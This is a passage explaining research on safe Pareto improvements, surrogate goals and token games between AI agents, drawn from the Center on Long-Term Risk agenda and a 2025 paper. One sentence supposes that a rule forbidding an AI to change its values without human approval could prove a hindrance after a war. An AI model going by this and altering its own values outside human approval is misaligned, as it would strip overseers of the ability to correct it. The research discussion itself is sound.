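The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda identifies several remaining problems with safe Pareto improvements. Agents may disagree about which one to adopt. They may also demand more because a clash would now do less harm, much as insured people may take more risks, so others might agree to take part only if demands don't rise. And an early decision could rule out these methods for good. For instance, if developers forbade an AI to change its values without human approval, it couldn't adopt a surrogate goal after a war had killed everyone who could approve it. According to the agenda, advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but this isn't certain enough to neglect the risk. The Center's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that its researchers have begun testing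 whether current models make commitments that would unwisely exclude these options.

Token games need much less inspection than surrogate goals. Others can check the commitments in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2025 paper afterwards by watching what happens, without knowing how either side makes its decisions. Courts or concern for reputation could enforce them among people and companies. A and B have no court, so they would need a treaty program that reads the two tokens, looks up the result and carries it out. Such a program could be short enough for both to inspect, but it would have to control the weapons and payments that the result involves.
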